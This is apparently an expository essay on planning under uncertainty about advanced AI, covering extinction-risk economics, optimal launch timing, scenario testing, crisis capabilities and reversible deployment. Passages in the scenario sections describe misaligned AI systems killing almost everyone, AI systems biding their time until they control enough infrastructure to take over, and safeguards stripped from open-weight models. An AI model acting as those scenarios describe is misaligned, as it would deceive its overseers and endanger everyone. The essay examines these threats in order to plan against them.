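Economists have tried to replace invented payoffs with standard estimates of what income and survival are worth to people. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for rapid growth.

In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% or 2% chance of extinction for each year people use it. Jones says he made these risks up. A typical American values a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption. People should keep using the AI as long as

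value of a year of life / annual consumption ≤ growth rate / yearly risk of extinction

With a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 10, so people should start. As they grow richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, and they should stop when the left-hand side reaches 10. With a risk of 2%, the right-hand side is 5, so they should never start.

How soon they should stop depends on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. At 2 or more, the gains from each doubling shrink so quickly that wellbeing has an upper limit.

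| Risk aversion | Years of use at 1% yearly risk | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If wellbeing has an upper limit, even limitless wealth may not justify much risk. In Jones's model with a risk aversion of 2, today's average American has a wellbeing of 6, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. Somebody who would otherwise stay at 6 forever should accept at most a 1 in 7 (about 14%) chance of death to get it. In a second model, where ordinary growth of 2% a year would have made people richer anyway, the highest acceptable chance of death is about 7%.

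The second model treats extinction as a one-off risk at the moment people adopt the AI. Jones also considers what happens if the AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
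|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer lives greatly raise the acceptable risk because extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. People would be risking their lives in exchange for more years of life. For someone with a risk aversion of 2 or 3, the case for taking a large risk therefore depends almost entirely on medical gains. The evidence on clinical trials gives reason to doubt that AI would double life expectancy quickly, and without that gain the acceptable risk is only a few per cent.

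Both models compare using the AI with never using it. Jones accepts that delay may be better if people can use the time to lower the risk. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, extended Jones's model to include safety progress during a pause. In August 2025 he reported that, after he corrected an error in his code, the results favored a pause in some cases where they previously had not.

### Jones on spending to reduce the risk

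*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should pay to make it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US output per person, about $85,000. If spending could remove the whole risk, this would justify spending 5–10% of income a year for 10 to 20 years.

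Jones is more cautious in his main calculation about what money can achieve. He assumes that the chance of extinction over the next decade is 1% and that spending could remove at most half of this risk. He also assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year, or 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%. When Jones varied the assumptions at random, the best level averaged above 8%, and most combinations justified spending at least 1%.

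For comparison, he notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He doesn't claim this was the right amount.

The estimates depend heavily on how well the spending works, which nobody has measured. Jones's equation puts the best level of spending at zero if the initial risk is below about 0.24%, or if spending a full year's GDP would eliminate less than about 15% of the removable risk. Unidentified harms are probably harder to reduce than known ones, because nobody can design a specific defence against them. If spending could remove at most a fifth of the risk instead of half, the best level would fall from 15.8% to 5.9% of GDP, which would still be an enormous research programme.

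These figures all leave out future generations. Including them raises Jones's estimate to 29.5% of GDP, according to the investment blog post *Preventing the Terminator scenario*.

### Bostrom on deaths during delay

Bostrom starts from the fact that about 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and he considers only the interests of people alive now.

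He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

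which is true for any *x* below 97%. If superintelligence raised the average only from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

People could also launch it later, when it is safer. Bostrom's formula for the best delay in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the chance of catastrophe if people launch now and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates are *m*₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after it. If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once. The formula gives these delays:

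| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow safety progress often favours an immediate launch because waiting achieves little, while very fast progress favours a short delay because the safety work is soon done.

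But the formula overstates how many people die during a short delay. A yearly death rate of 1 in 40 would mean about 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Most people alive today are young or middle-aged, so their risk of dying in the next few years is much lower than an average of 40 remaining years suggests. With the real death rate of about 0.76%, an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year would justify waiting about 11 years instead of 8 months. The justified wait is somewhat shorter than that because death rates rise as today's population ages, but a delay of several years still looks much better than Bostrom's simple model implies.

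Bostrom also calculates that discounting future benefits by 3% a year increases the best delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years, for a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. But if life after a successful launch would be much better than life today, discounting can favour an earlier launch, because waiting postpones the improvement.

Bostrom also allows for risk aversion about length of life. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. However, he assumes only mild aversion. When he compares launching now with never launching, this aversion makes 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, rather than 35 times, and lowers the highest acceptable risk only from 97% to 93%. Someone who thought that years beyond a normal lifespan added little would accept much less risk. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks people place less value on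 long lives mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness.

In his more detailed models, safety work speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. The best choice in these models is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. The pause gives researchers time to learn from tests, and its length depends on the results.

### The weight given to future people

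Bostrom leaves out people who have not been born. If a planner includes them, deaths during a delay still count against waiting, but extinction also prevents every later generation from existing. An earlier paper by Binder, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), models the survival of humanity as a whole. In this model, humanity should wait until another year of safety work would raise its chance of survival by no more than that year's other dangers would lower it. Binder was surprised that accepting a risk of a few per cent could still be rational, and found that people who cared only about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

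The difference can be large. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50% if people launch now and falls by 10% a year, as in Bostrom's example. Under his formula, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the chance has fallen to 19%. If other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, a planner who cares only about preventing extinction should wait about 38 years, until the risk from AI is 0.9%. By then, most people who are now over 50 would be dead.

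A planner could account for future people by multiplying every loss in the last column of the invented payoff table by ten. Fast development would then have the highest expected value only if *c* was below 0.13%, and the pause would be best if *c* was above 1.6%.

In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. With a risk aversion of 2 and infinite consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if people live no longer than before. If AI also halves the death rate, it raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation enjoys the longer lives. This increase depends on comparing AI with never using it. If people could get the same longer lives a few decades later at a much lower risk, a planner who cared about all those generations would have a strong reason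 to wait.

In a LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader argues that the paper assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and that people will still quote it to support acceleration. The reader adds that people alive today care about more than how long and how well they live. Bostrom replies that he doesn't endorse the paper's narrow view as the whole truth, but that it is useful to study one part of a complicated question at a time. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" under present circumstances.

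The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient decides whether to risk an operation, but a developer that launches superintelligence takes the risk for everyone. Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests differ: the old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch, while the young and comfortable have more to lose. He argues that prioritising the worst off would favour launching sooner. But a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old could accept all of his numbers and still want different dates, and calculating average life expectancy cannot settle whose date to use.

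## Testing plans against many possible futures

A payoff table with three columns leaves out most of what could affect a plan for AI, such as how fast the technology advances and how many companies lead it. Planners can test each plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of these conditions and look for the ones where it fails. The best-known method for this is Robust Decision Making, which Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed from the 1990s onwards.

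The method grew out of a 1982 argument at RAND about what models are for. While a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged RAND's combat modellers to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying that their simulations offered insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered what use such insight was. Lempert answers that even a model too crude to predict the future can show which assumptions a plan depends on.

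### The five steps

First, the decision-makers and their analysts list the uncertainties they cannot control, the plans they could choose, the causal links between plans and results, and the measures of success. A computer then runs each plan through many combinations of the uncertainties. The analysts look for conditions common to the failures, then compare the plans, including the trade-offs each requires to do well in particular futures. Finally, they use what they have learned to design better plans, which go through the same tests and comparisons.

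To compare plans by expected value, people first have to agree on probabilities. Robust Decision Making starts with the plans, so people who disagree about when AGI will arrive can still agree on the conditions under which a plan would fail.

In an early study, David Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should fight climate change with a carbon tax alone or also subsidise clean technology. Their model had 30 uncertain quantities, and even three values for each would have produced about 206 trillion combinations. They used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 futures that differed as much as possible but still matched economic history from 1950 to 2000.

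The tax and subsidy together did better than the tax alone, unless clean technology spread easily or climate change did little damage. Even then, the combination was only slightly worse. The researchers had concentrated on a few of the 30 quantities, so they had a computer vary the others to look for a future that contradicted their conclusion, but it found none.

### A small example with AI

Suppose AI developers copy one another's methods, so their models all share a hidden fault. The developers can repair the harm if they remove the fault before they build two more generations of models. After that, too much depends on the fault for them to repair the harm. The numbers in this example are invented.

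The planners are unsure about three things:

- A new generation of models may arrive every 3, 6 or 12 months.
- There may be 2, 5 or 10 leading developers.
- People may need 3, 12 or 36 months after release to notice the harm.

This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 futures. The developers also have to agree on what to do, which takes longer if there are more of them:

months to repair = months to notice + number of developers

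The planners have two plans. Under "monitoring", developers pool their incident reports, which halves the time needed to notice a harm. Under "testing", they test every model for six extra months before release. This catches harms that take three months to notice and reveals slower ones six months sooner. With ten developers, however, competition leads them all to abandon the agreement and skip the extra tests.

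For example, if a new generation arrives every six months, the developers have 12 months to repair the harm. If there are five developers and the harm normally takes 12 months to notice, monitoring leads to a repair after 6 + 5 = 11 months, which is soon enough. With ten developers, the repair takes 6 + 10 = 16 months, which is too late.

| New generation every | Monitoring succeeds in | Testing succeeds in |
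|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 of 9 futures | 2 of 9 |
| 6 months | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| 12 months | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| All speeds | 14 of 27 | 12 of 27 |

Monitoring succeeds in more of the 27 futures, but someone who expects very fast progress could reasonably prefer testing. The totals are not probabilities, because nobody has grounds for treating the futures as equally likely.

To improve the plans, the planners need a short description of when each one fails. Testing fails if the harm takes three years to notice, or if there are ten developers and a new generation arrives at least every six months. This covers 13 of the plan's 15 failures and none of its successes. Monitoring fails if a new generation arrives every three months, or if one arrives every six months and the harm takes three years to notice. This covers 11 of the plan's 13 failures but wrongly includes one future in which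 the plan succeeds.

In a real study, an algorithm searches for such descriptions among thousands of results. The analysts have to balance accuracy against simplicity, because a minister could not use a description with fifteen conditions.

The description of monitoring misses two failures, both involving ten developers, who need ten months to agree. The planners could therefore get developers to accept a recall procedure in advance, so that withdrawing a fault always takes one month. Monitoring with recall succeeds in 18 futures. It fails only if the harm would normally go unnoticed for four or more generations, regardless of the number of developers.

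The planners can then compare further additions.

| Plan | Successes out of 27 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and recall | 18 | Developers must share reports and accept recalls |
| The same, plus testing | 20 | Models arrive six months later unless there are ten developers |
| The same, plus a limit of one generation every six months instead of testing | 21 | Slower progress in the futures where it would have been fastest |

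The limit does slightly better than testing and has no downside if progress is slow anyway. But the table assumes that the ten developers who would abandon the testing agreement would obey the limit. If they ignored the limit too, both plans would succeed in 20 futures, and the choice between them would depend on their downsides.

### One detailed story

The results of such a test depend on which futures the planners include. The simplest test uses a single story, and the best-known example is *AI 2027*, in which AI systems take over AI research. Its writers did not just pick the most likely event for each month because, as Lifland told AXRP, that would have left out too many surprises. A dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month would never appear in a story written that way, even though it has a 52% chance of happening within two years.

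The story has two endings. In one, developers keep racing and misaligned AI systems eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, the leading company slows down for a few months and its AI turns out to be safe. The writers tried to write a happy ending that didn't rely on solving the safety problem within two or three months, but they couldn't make the international politics realistic. This exposed a weakness in plans that depend on a long slowdown.

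Early in 2026 the forecasters also checked their predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They judged that most of their descriptive predictions were on schedule, but that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the story's pace. For example, they had predicted a best score of 85% on a well-known coding test in mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly above the story's $18 billion.

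The group got 65% by averaging the predictions by category, because seven of the 15 concern computing power. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%. The most important claims are also the hardest to grade. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can yet measure whether a model is "aligned" the way they can measure its coding score.

In the story, the leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals, but the AI Futures Project estimated the real lead among top American companies at 0–2 months. A plan that depends on the leader using several months of its lead for safety work would therefore look much better in the story than in reality.

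### A small set of scenarios

Using a few contrasting scenarios makes it harder to build a plan around the details of just one. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios, each with two endings. They differ mainly in whether progress is fast or gradual, and in whether one developer dominates or several compete.

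The fastest scenario, "Take-off", has two endings that share the same history until early 2030. By then, AI systems run whole organisations and people have learned to trust them. In one ending the systems continue to serve human welfare, while in the other most of them have been waiting until they controlled enough infrastructure to take over. A plan that relies on visible signs of trouble before 2030 would lead to the same actions in both cases.

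*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways AI might advance or slow down, as a baseline for the OECD's analysis. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British officials five futures to test policies against.

People can remember and discuss five futures, and each person is likely to find one that seems plausible before facing the less comfortable ones. But a small set can easily be lopsided. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that 12 of the 15 scenarios the US government once used for emergency planning involved terrorism. Preparations that did well across that set were mainly for terrorism.

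Agreement across a set of scenarios can also mislead. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, reports rapid transformation in all its scenarios, however capable AI becomes, and concludes that regulation is too slow. This may well be right, but the same team wrote every scenario, so the agreement could reflect a belief its members already shared.

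### Thousands of generated cases

A computer can generate the possible futures that lie between a handful of scenarios. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a LessWrong post, argues that preparing for only the one to three most likely futures is often futile. It proposes generating thousands of futures and designing policies that can adapt, and suggests starting with shared software models of the parts of the problem that interest many AI policy groups.

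Running thousands of cases can reveal combinations nobody would think to write a story about. In the small example, few people would have guessed that how well monitoring with recall works depends on how many generations pass before anyone notices the harm. But somebody has to write the equations first, and varying the numbers in a bad equation doesn't correct it. Economists building models of climate policy had decades of data on how energy technologies spread, whereas nobody has data on how ten companies would respond to a recall of superhuman AI.

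Planners can combine the three approaches. They might generate thousands of cases, find the conditions under which a plan fails, and then write one detailed story about those conditions so that officials can see who would have to do what.

### RAND's sorting of policies by timeline

Sarma and colleagues at RAND apply the same idea to the timing of AGI, though without running a simulation. They compare this approach with defence planning, where officials prepare for a plausible and serious attack without first agreeing on how likely it is. They ask which policies would be useful whether transformative AI arrived in 2030, in 2050 or through an entirely different technology.

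| Policy | Timeline on which it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Government technical expertise | Any |
| The ability to evaluate AI systems and track their progress | Any |
| Forums for international coordination | Any |
| Safety research by developers | Any |
| Aggressive safety requirements in the near term | Short |
| A wait-and-see approach to jobs | Long |

A common argument for preparing early is that too little preparation could be disastrous, while too much wastes only some money. Sarma and colleagues object that this could justify almost any amount of spending. Premature regulation can also protect large companies from competition and discourage useful research, and nobody can count the inventions it prevents. Policies that would be worth having even if the disaster never happened avoid much of this dispute.

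Even these policies would not help on every timeline. An evaluation institute that takes three years to build would be useful if AGI arrived in 2035 or 2050, but too late if it arrived in 2028. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many preparations would not be ready under the shortest credible forecasts. They recommend starting at once and prioritising measures that take little time. They also warn that governments need to prepare for mass unemployment before it happens, because retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to set up.

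Sarma and colleagues disclose that three language models, GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, drafted most of their report. Many of the policies in it would apply to the companies that make these models. Readers have some reason to check the report's facts against the original sources, but they can judge the sorting by the arguments given for it.

### Planning for crises by capability

Mengesha and colleagues propose asking what a government must be able to do in an AI crisis, rather than which crisis is most likely. They define a "capability" as an action that a government can take, such as cutting off an AI system's access to computing power. Emergency powers and reliable communications are familiar examples that help in both floods and epidemics.

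They collected just under 30 scenarios about loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each threat, they chose three questions with two possible answers each, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to match each combination of answers. They then asked whether each capability would help in each scenario, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response could succeed without it. They also rated each capability's effectiveness and side effects.

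The team had time to rate only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule the team tried. But under a rule that counted only actions able to change the course of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in just 4% of scenarios. Containing an AI system already in use qualified in 32%, the highest share.

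Mengesha and colleagues say this ranking is tentative. Another reason for caution is that "mobilising institutions" is such a broad description that we would expect it to help in most crises. A capability that helps in almost every scenario may also not be enough on its own in any of them. In some loss-of-control scenarios, the team judged 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable, so a government with eleven of those 12 could still fail.

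The proposal leads to two inexpensive steps. Governments could decide in advance which institution would lead the response to each kind of AI crisis, and check that the institution has working contacts with developers and foreign regulators. Mengesha and colleagues cite Chatham House research that found that in the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and the COVID pandemic, officials built such networks only once the crisis was under way.

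### The uncertainty nobody listed

Robust Decision Making varies only the uncertainties that someone has listed. An unlisted uncertainty stays the same in every run, so running more futures cannot reveal it. A planner in 1930 could have tested chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants against thousands of combinations of leaks, fires and prices. They would have performed better than ammonia in nearly every combination, and their effect on the ozone layer would not have appeared in any of the results.

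The small AI example has a gap of this kind, because all 27 futures assume that developers can withdraw a faulty model. One ending in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* shows how this could be false. A company publishes its model's weights, the numbers people need to run it, and a group of researchers later breaks the safeguards. Copies without safeguards spread online, criminals use them for cyberattacks, and nobody can take them back. If the faulty models in the example were public, monitoring with recall would fail in all 27 futures. With testing added, the plan would succeed only in the six where developers catch the harm before release.

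Planners can also leave out options, and a computer can only recommend a plan that someone has given it. In *AI under great uncertainty*, Nordström (2021) argues that public decisions about AI may involve unidentified options as well as unidentified consequences, and that people may not even know where the decision begins and ends.

Scenarios written by outsiders can help. The planners who thought of recalls had no reason to question them, but someone writing about open models did, because published weights can't be recalled. Outsiders are most useful if they have different training and had no part in designing the plan. They may still miss what everyone else misses, and nobody outside chemistry could have supplied the missing fact about ozone.

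Another remedy is to add a setback without specifying its cause, for example by assuming that removing a fault takes six months longer than expected.

| Plan | Successes before the setback | Successes after it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and recall | 18 | 9 |
| The same, plus testing | 20 | 15 |
| The same, plus a limit of one generation every six months | 21 | 12 |

Testing now does best when recalls are delayed, because developers don't have to recall a system for a fault they caught before release. The planners learned this without knowing what might cause the delay. But they had to choose which step to delay, and a delay to testing would have favoured a different plan. It is better to try several setbacks, each affecting a different step, than to rely on one.

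Planners can also start from effects instead of causes. A hospital's generator works whether a storm, a cyberattack or a rogue AI system has cut off the electricity. Officials could list what society cannot do without, such as power, payments, food and communications, and ask how people would manage if each one failed for a month. The capabilities that Mengesha and colleagues describe serve a similar purpose. Planning from effects works best when the effects are sudden and visible. It would have done little against leaded petrol, which gradually lowered the intelligence of children who seemed healthy.

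### Signs of false reassurance

When a plan succeeds in every future tested, that is a reason to check whether the range of futures was too narrow. If the planners in the small example had left out harms that take three years to notice, the plan with the limit would have succeeded in all 18 remaining futures. People took about 44 years to identify the danger of chlorofluorocarbons, so a three-year delay is not extreme, though the planners might have thought it was.

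It also helps to look for assumptions that all the scenarios share. Pandemic influenza was at the top of the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but according to Mengesha and colleagues, the preparations did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. A few scenarios about diseases that spread in other ways might have corrected this, but more scenarios with different numbers of influenza deaths would not have.

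If the people who wrote the plan also chose the futures, and they changed nothing after seeing the results, they may have been looking for approval. They can check by giving someone else a day to find a plausible future in which the plan fails. If that person finds one within a few hours, the plan's success in thousands of other futures is not very reassuring.

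## Setting triggers and keeping decisions reversible

Nobody can test a plan against a harm they haven't foreseen, so a plan for AI also needs ways to notice mistakes and undo them. These are easiest to build early. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can most easily change a technology when they know least about its harms, and that by the time they can see the harms, changing it has become slow and expensive. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma.

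Collingridge's main example was the car, as *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Today those problems are obvious, but so much else depends on cars that change is difficult. AI products can become hard to withdraw much sooner. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then 15 months old, with GPT-5. Many users protested, and OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers within days.

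Collingridge thought it was hopeless to try to predict the harms of a new technology. He advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and fix it before it does much damage. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list suggestions of his such as keeping several technical options available and choosing designs that tolerate errors. A system made of many small units also leaves more options open than one made of a few very large ones.

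Croy objects that keeping decisions correctable costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to spend on this without some prediction. A car maker in 1908 could not have budgeted for monitoring air pollution that nobody expected. The mistakes might also turn out to be trivial. Croy more modestly advises making sure that at least some of the options under development are easy to correct.

The record since 1980 is better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways, so regulators can often act in time. A new kind of engine, for example, still emits gases that chemists understand. Risks have been harder to manage in three cases, all of which apply to advanced AI: when the way they cause harm is new, when they depend on how people react, and when the technology is a broad and poorly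 defined set of abilities.

### The Thames flood plan

London's flood planners face a milder version of the problem. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates, has kept storm tides out of the city since the 1980s. Its designers meant it to give full protection until 2030. Replacing it too early would waste billions of pounds and replacing it too late could be disastrous, but nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. In *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?*, Reeder and Ranger estimate that extreme water levels will most likely rise 90 cm by 2100, with a rise of 2.7 metres unlikely but possible.

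The planners began with the defences instead of the forecasts. They worked out how much water each part of the system could withstand, what they could do when it reached its limit, and which sequences of measures, called adaptive pathways, would keep London safe at different rates of sea-level rise. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, by Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, describes the general method as agreeing on a long-term vision, committing to short-term actions, and setting up a framework to guide later ones.

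Planners track signposts to know when to move to the next measure. Signposts are observable quantities that help show which future is unfolding, and a trigger is a signpost value at which planners review or change the plan. *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives the main limits for the Thames. An "extreme" water level here is one with a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year, and heights are measured from the British mapping reference level.

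| Signpost | Limit | Work to finish before reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of times the Barrier closes each year | 50 | Raise the walls upstream by 0.5 metres, and later by another 0.5 |
| Extreme water level at Southend, near the sea | 5.24 metres | Raise the walls downstream by 0.3 or 0.6 metres |
| Extreme water level at the Barrier | 6.5 metres | Improve or replace the Barrier, and raise the downstream walls by another 1–1.5 metres |

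The planners have four options for the Barrier: make it taller, add areas that store floodwater, build a new barrier downstream, or build one with locks and a backup set of gates. They don't have to choose yet. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, officials check the signposts every five years and update the plan every ten.

The first full update, the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, moved the deadline for raising the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing the Barrier's future from 2050 to 2040. It also kept all four options open, because a new review found that their costs and benefits were closer than the planners had thought. When scientists had earlier cut their worst-case forecast for 2100 from 4.2 to 2.7 metres, the near-term recommendations stayed the same.

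People planning for AI can use the same method, but under less favourable conditions. Officials can measure the Thames with a gauge, but AI test results can be less reliable because a company can train a model to do well on the test. Flooding is also a familiar harm, whereas a signpost chosen for one AI harm may give no warning of another that nobody has identified.

### How early a trigger has to be

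A trigger has to come before the limit, because the response takes time. If a signpost rises steadily:

trigger = limit − yearly increase × years needed to respond

Suppose the annual number of Barrier closures rises by one each year and raising the walls takes 15 years. To finish by the time closures reach 50 a year, work has to start when they reach 35. If the annual number rises by two each year, work has to start at 20.

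Measures of AI capability often grow exponentially, which makes late triggers much more dangerous. If a measure doubles at regular intervals:

trigger = limit / 2^(response time / doubling time)

Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every four months, and safeguards must be working before it reaches some limit. If developers need a year to build the safeguards, they have to start when the ability is at an eighth of the limit. If they need three years, they have to start at 1/512 of the limit, when the ability may be too weak to measure. But if the safeguards are ready and take only a month to switch on, the trigger can be at 84% of the limit. Preparing the response in advance therefore helps more than measuring the ability more precisely.

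The response time includes the time between checks. Checking every five years is enough for the Thames, but the ability in this example would grow eightfold between yearly checks. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking several indicators in real time, because yearly assessments would be too slow if very capable AI arrived in the late 2020s.

Early triggers also cause more false alarms. Suppose that 2% of new models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test would flag 18 dangerous ones and 98 safe ones, so about 16% of alarms would be correct. If the flagged models then took a second, independent test that was equally accurate, about 62% of those flagged again would be dangerous, though the second test would miss about two of the 18 dangerous ones. After a single alarm, it therefore makes more sense to pause briefly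 and run another test than to abandon the model.

### The value of waiting

In a 1974 paper on the development of wild land, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that an irreversible decision has a hidden disadvantage, because the people who make it can't use what they learn later to change it. Waiting can therefore be worthwhile even for someone who isn't especially cautious.

Suppose that deploying an AI system has a 95% chance of bringing 100 units of benefit and a 5% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 1,000. All of these numbers are invented. Deploying now is worth:

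0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45

Waiting costs 10 units, which could include patients who go without new treatments. If the system is harmful, there is a probability *q* that people discover this while they wait and cancel the deployment. Waiting is then worth:

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × (1 − *q*) × 1,000 − 10 = 35 + 50*q*

Waiting is better only if *q* is above 20%.

| Chance of discovering the harm (*q*) | Value of waiting | Value of deploying now |
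|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35 | 45 |
| 20% | 45 | 45 |
| 50% | 60 | 45 |
| 90% | 80 | 45 |

A delay loses 10 units if nobody learns anything during it. People also have to be willing to act on what they learn, and the calculation assumes that they never cancel a safe system by mistake. If they cancelled 10% of safe systems, *q* would have to be above 39%.

The best way to learn about a system is often to use it on a small scale and watch it closely. Suppose that laboratory study would reveal the harm only 10% of the time, but a year of use by 2% of the eventual users would reveal it 60% of the time. Delaying for laboratory study is worth 40 units, which is less than deploying now. Limited use is worth about 64 units, after subtracting the small amount of harm to the first users.

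But some harms appear only at scale. If 2% as many people had used chlorofluorocarbons, the damage to the ozone layer would have been much harder to detect. Automated traders might cause a crash only when most of the market uses them. Limited use would be worth about 37 units if it had a 5% chance of revealing the harm, and deploying now would again look better.

Developers can increase use in stages. If the damage grows in proportion to the number of users, discovering it at 10% of full use limits it to about 100 units instead of 1,000. This doesn't work for harms that take decades to appear, or that arrive suddenly once use passes some unknown level. For those, developers need other evidence, such as simulations of many AI systems interacting, or a way to limit the damage afterwards.

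Limiting the damage can be worth more than waiting. If people could withdraw the system quickly enough to reduce the loss from 1,000 units to 200, deploying now would be worth 85 units instead of 45. Waiting would then be no better, even if it were certain to reveal the harm. The ability to withdraw is worth 40 units when the chance of harm is 5%, but only 4 when it is 0.5%. Croy is therefore right that deciding how much to spend on reversibility requires some prediction, but a rough estimate of the harm's likelihood and size is enough, even if nobody can describe the harm itself.

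### Measures that work for unidentified harms

Several precautions limit damage whatever its cause.

| Measure | How it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Fewer people are exposed when a harm appears | Misses harms that appear only at scale |
| Incident reporting | People can spot patterns across many companies | Staff may not recognise an incident, or may fear blame |
| Independent monitoring | The people looking for harm don't profit from missing it | They need access, and a record from before the change |
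| Backups | People can restore lost data and systems | An attacker who can reach the backup can destroy it too |
| Ability to withdraw a system | Exposure stops | Fails if copies are public or people cannot manage without it |
| Spare capacity in essential services | Hospitals, power and payments keep working | Costs money while nobody needs it |

American aviation has a good model for incident reporting. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have sent confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which doesn't regulate them and so cannot punish them. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the safety of aviation and nuclear power partly to this kind of learning and partly to several layers of backup. It also helped that a few competent organisations ran the riskiest equipment. That is true of the largest AI models today, but much less so of smaller models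 that anyone can download.

Monitoring is most useful if it begins before anyone suspects a problem. British scientists could recognise the hole in the ozone layer because they had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since the 1950s, long before anybody worried about chlorofluorocarbons. Governments could start recording how well people work, learn and sleep without AI, since nobody will be able to collect this information once almost everyone uses it.

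Backups have to be out of reach of whatever goes wrong. In 2017, the NotPetya malware wiped computers across the shipping company Maersk and destroyed all but one copy of the directory that controlled access to its network. The remaining copy, in Ghana, survived because a power cut had disconnected the server before the attack. Companies can keep a backup disconnected on purpose instead of relying on that kind of luck.

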